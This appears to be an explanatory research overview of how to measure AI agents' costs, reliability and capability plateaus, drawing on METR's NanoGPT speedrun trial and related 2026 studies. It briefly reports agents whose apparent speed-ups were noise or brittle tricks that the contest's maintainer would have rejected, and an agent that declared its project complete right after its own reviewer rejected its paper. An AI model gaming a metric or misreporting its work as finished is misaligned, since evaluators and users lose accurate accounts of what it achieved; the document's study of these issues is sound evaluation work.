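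Erol and colleagues then find the cheapest option for each problem, counting a human expert as one of the options, and call its cost the frontier cost-of-pass. Suppose an agent costs $20 per attempt, always solves one problem and never solves another, and an expert charges $100 for either. The cheapest options cost $20 and $100, or $60 on average. This assumes that the user knows in advance which problem the agent can solve. A user who doesn't know could try the agent on both and pay an expert for the one it fails, which costs an average of $70 per problem, excluding the cost of checking the agent's answers.

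GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, has a measure that includes the checking. As METR describes it, the user tries the agent once, has an expert review the result and pays for human work if the result isn't good enough. With an attempt that costs c, a review that costs r, a success rate of w and a human price of h, the average cost is

c + r + (1 − w) × h

If an agent's attempt costs $20, reviewing it costs $15, and the agent succeeds half the time, a finished task costs $85 on average when a human does the failed ones for $100 each. Trying the agent first saves money only if its success rate multiplied by the human's price is greater than the combined cost of the attempt and the review.

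Between May 2024 and February 2025, the part of the frontier cost-of-pass that was falling halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on harder ones from AIME. On simpler arithmetic and on questions of knowledge, the cost dropped sharply and then levelled off. Taking a majority vote of three or four answers didn't lower the frontier cost-of-pass on any of the six datasets, so the extra accuracy never justified the extra cost. The measure always uses the cheapest option so far, so it can never rise. It can show that affordability has stopped improving, but not that the best models are becoming more expensive to run.

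Success rates have a different weakness, since progress seems to slow as they approach 100%. One remedy is to count the nines in the success rate p:

nines = −log10(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Three successive models that score 50%, 90% and 98% have 0.3, 1.0 and 1.7 nines, so on this scale their gains are equal.

The better scale depends on how people use the agent. Going from two nines (99%) to three (99.9%) hardly matters to someone who checks every step. For an agent that has to get 1,000 steps right without checks, it raises the chance of success from one in 23,000 to 37%. High reliability also takes many trials to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. Changing the scale also can't fix a saturated set of tasks. If one task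 in 50 is faulty, even a perfect agent will score only 1.7 nines.

The choice of scale also affects whether affordable capability seems to fall behind the frontier. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a frontier developer, whose training spending grows exponentially, with one whose spending stays fixed. They prove that on any score with an upper limit, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero, as long as better hardware and algorithms keep improving both developers' models. On a measure without a limit, such as the time horizon, the gap can persist or grow.

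They illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct. Cheap models will eventually be almost as good for this engineer as expensive ones, because both will be close to 100% accurate. The other engineer wants an agent to complete the longest tasks it can with a tolerable error rate, so a better model is always more useful. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100% therefore can't show affordable capability falling permanently behind, even if that is happening on longer tasks.

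### METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest has a clear numerical goal and a record of human progress, so METR could compare agents with people on a program that people had already improved many times.

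To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours spent on all the contributions, and corrected the results because the model's estimates for those six were too low. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure includes time spent on ideas that failed, but excludes time spent discussing ideas, most of the outside research that contributors drew on, and computing costs, which were only a few hundred dollars per improvement.

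METR then started six models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and let each spend about $10,000 over five days. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but the gains vanished when METR retimed each solution more than 40 times. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tests hundreds of useless changes will find some that look faster. The best two models made real improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300.

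Some of these gains were of little use outside the test. One change by GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once training had almost reached the target, which the contest's maintainer would have rejected as brittle. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. If the agents' curves are flat near their horizons, counting only those changes shortens the horizons in proportion, to about $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5.

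Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so making tokens free would have cut their cost by at most about 30%. METR thinks much of this experimental spending was avoidable, because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and ran many experiments. It expects a better scaffold to achieve the same gains for less money without changing the horizons much, as in the worked example where the agent's price halved.

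The estimate of human productivity matters far more. METR recalculated the horizons with two other values:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are 2.5 times as productive as METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon is 27 times shorter and falls below GPT-5.5's. In the invented example, doubling the person's productivity only halved the horizon, because the agent made most of its progress very cheaply. The real agents improved more slowly, so a more productive person would overtake them almost at once. The trial is good evidence that these models added little to a program people had already optimised, but the models' horizons in dollars are very uncertain.

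The trial is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that it left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and stronger models have since followed. The starting record also included some improvements made by AI, which probably left less for the agents to find.

In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 experts and 20 models chose experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent carried out every experiment. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. If an agent is ahead of people at every budget, the two curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon, but evaluators can still compare what agents and people spend to reach the same score.

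TasteVal also shows that two measures of the same runs can give very different trends. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores, which ignore how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

### Why agents win at small budgets and lose at large ones

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. A person picks more slowly but can reach every apple. The apples stand for possible improvements to a program, and the share still unpicked is

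λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that the agent can find. The person and the agent spend x_H and x_A dollars, and r_H and r_A are the rates per dollar at which they find the remaining improvements. Both can find the improvements in the first term, but only the person can find those in the second.

Suppose 40% of the improvements are within the agent's reach, and the agent finds those ten times as fast per dollar as the person does. With r_A at 1/1,000 and r_H at 1/10,000, each working alone would find these shares:

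| Spending | Agent alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

In the model, running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run finds nearly all the improvements the agent can find. Spending a second $5,000 on the agent yields only another 0.3% of the improvements, compared with another 24% from spending it on the person.

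The cheapest plan is to start with the agent and switch to the person once the next dollar would achieve the same with either. The agent's spending at that point is

(1 / r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H))

which is 1,000 × ln(6), or about $1,800, in this example. If the company has $5,000 and spends the rest on the person, it finds 52% of the improvements, compared with about 40% from either alone. A company that hands work back to people after a while may therefore be using agents well.

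According to the model, an agent's horizon also depends on what other agents have already done. Earlier human work removes low and high apples in equal proportion, so it doesn't change how the agent compares with a person, but earlier work by agents removes only the low ones. If METR repeated its trial on a program that agents had already optimised, the same agent would have a shorter horizon, which could look like a decline in ability.

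A new AI model with a higher ceiling would bring a burst of progress, followed by another flat stretch. Progress at the frontier can therefore be steady even if each AI model plateaus. This theoretical model is deliberately simple and leaves out how a person's discovery might open up new improvements for agents. The theoretical model fits the NanoGPT record reasonably well. Two early contributions by AI each sped up training by about 1% through more efficient code, whereas Muon, a training method invented by a person, cut the time by 21%.

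### A test for all three plateaus

A test that could find all three kinds of plateau needs tasks of many lengths, including some that people can finish and current agents can't. Programs should score some tasks and people should judge the rest. Agents should attempt the program-scored tasks both with and without access to the score. If performance levels off only when agents can't see the score, they may be able to produce a good result but not recognise it.

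The budgets should start at a small fraction of the human price and double until performance stops improving, even past the human price. METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget, since someone with a week to work will plan differently from someone with a day. Each budget therefore needs separate runs, instead of one long run cut off at several points.

One flat stretch doesn't establish a plateau. *Infrathon* (2026) gave agents long optimisation tasks in AI infrastructure and found that many runs were close to their final scores halfway through, but 33 of the 150 runs improved by more than 10% in the second half, and on three tasks the leader at the halfway point didn't win. A reasonable rule is to stop only after two doublings in a row have added almost nothing. Evaluators should also compare one long run with several short ones at the same total cost. In *Infrathon*,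 the long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons.

Measuring the ceiling also requires recording why each run ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents stopped with less than half of their token budget spent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Raising such an agent's budget would produce a flat performance curve, but that would not show that more work was useless. For this reason, METR's NanoGPT scaffold prompted agents to keep working.

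People should attempt the same tasks as the agents, with the same tools, and evaluators should record their scores throughout and count their failures. The group should include newcomers to a project and people who already know it, since their speeds can differ severalfold. Another group should work with agents, because many people now use them that way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

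The cost of each run should include tokens, experiments, failed attempts, checking and repairs. Leaving any of these out can make an agent seem to have improved when it hasn't. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work on web-browsing agents in which add-ons for memory and skills rarely beat a plain agent with the same token budget. To compare generations, evaluators should rerun older models on the same tasks with the same budgets, and add new tasks that none of the models could have seen in training. They should report costs at both current and fixed prices to distinguish improvements in the models from drops in token prices.

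Such a test would be expensive. Suppose it has 50 tasks for which people charge $1,000 on average, and seven budgets, doubling from 1/32 of the human price to twice that price. Running a task once at each budget would cost up to about $4,000, so five repetitions of the whole test would cost up to $1 million per model, not counting payments to people. Cutting off long runs to simulate smaller budgets would be much cheaper, but it would make agents look worse at those budgets.

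A single-model plateau would show as a curve that stays flat over several doublings, even though the agent keeps working and people can still solve the remaining tasks. Evaluators would need to get the same result with several short runs and with a different scaffold before attributing the plateau to the model.

The frontier has plateaued only if the curves of several successive releases reach nearly the same height, even at the largest budgets and on tasks with plenty of room for improvement. McFadyen and colleagues argue that comparisons between generations need a wide range of shared budgets, because newer models may outperform older ones only at larger budgets. If a new model reaches the same height for less money, agents have become cheaper but not more capable.

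To find the affordability ceiling, the evaluators would calculate the full cost of a usable result at each task length and find the length at which agents become more expensive than people. They would then compare that length with the longest tasks agents can do at any price. Suppose one generation of agents can do tasks of up to 40 hours, and tasks of up to 20 hours for less than a person would charge. If the next generation raises those limits to 160 and 40 hours, the affordable length has doubled, but its share of the maximum length has fallen from half to a quarter.
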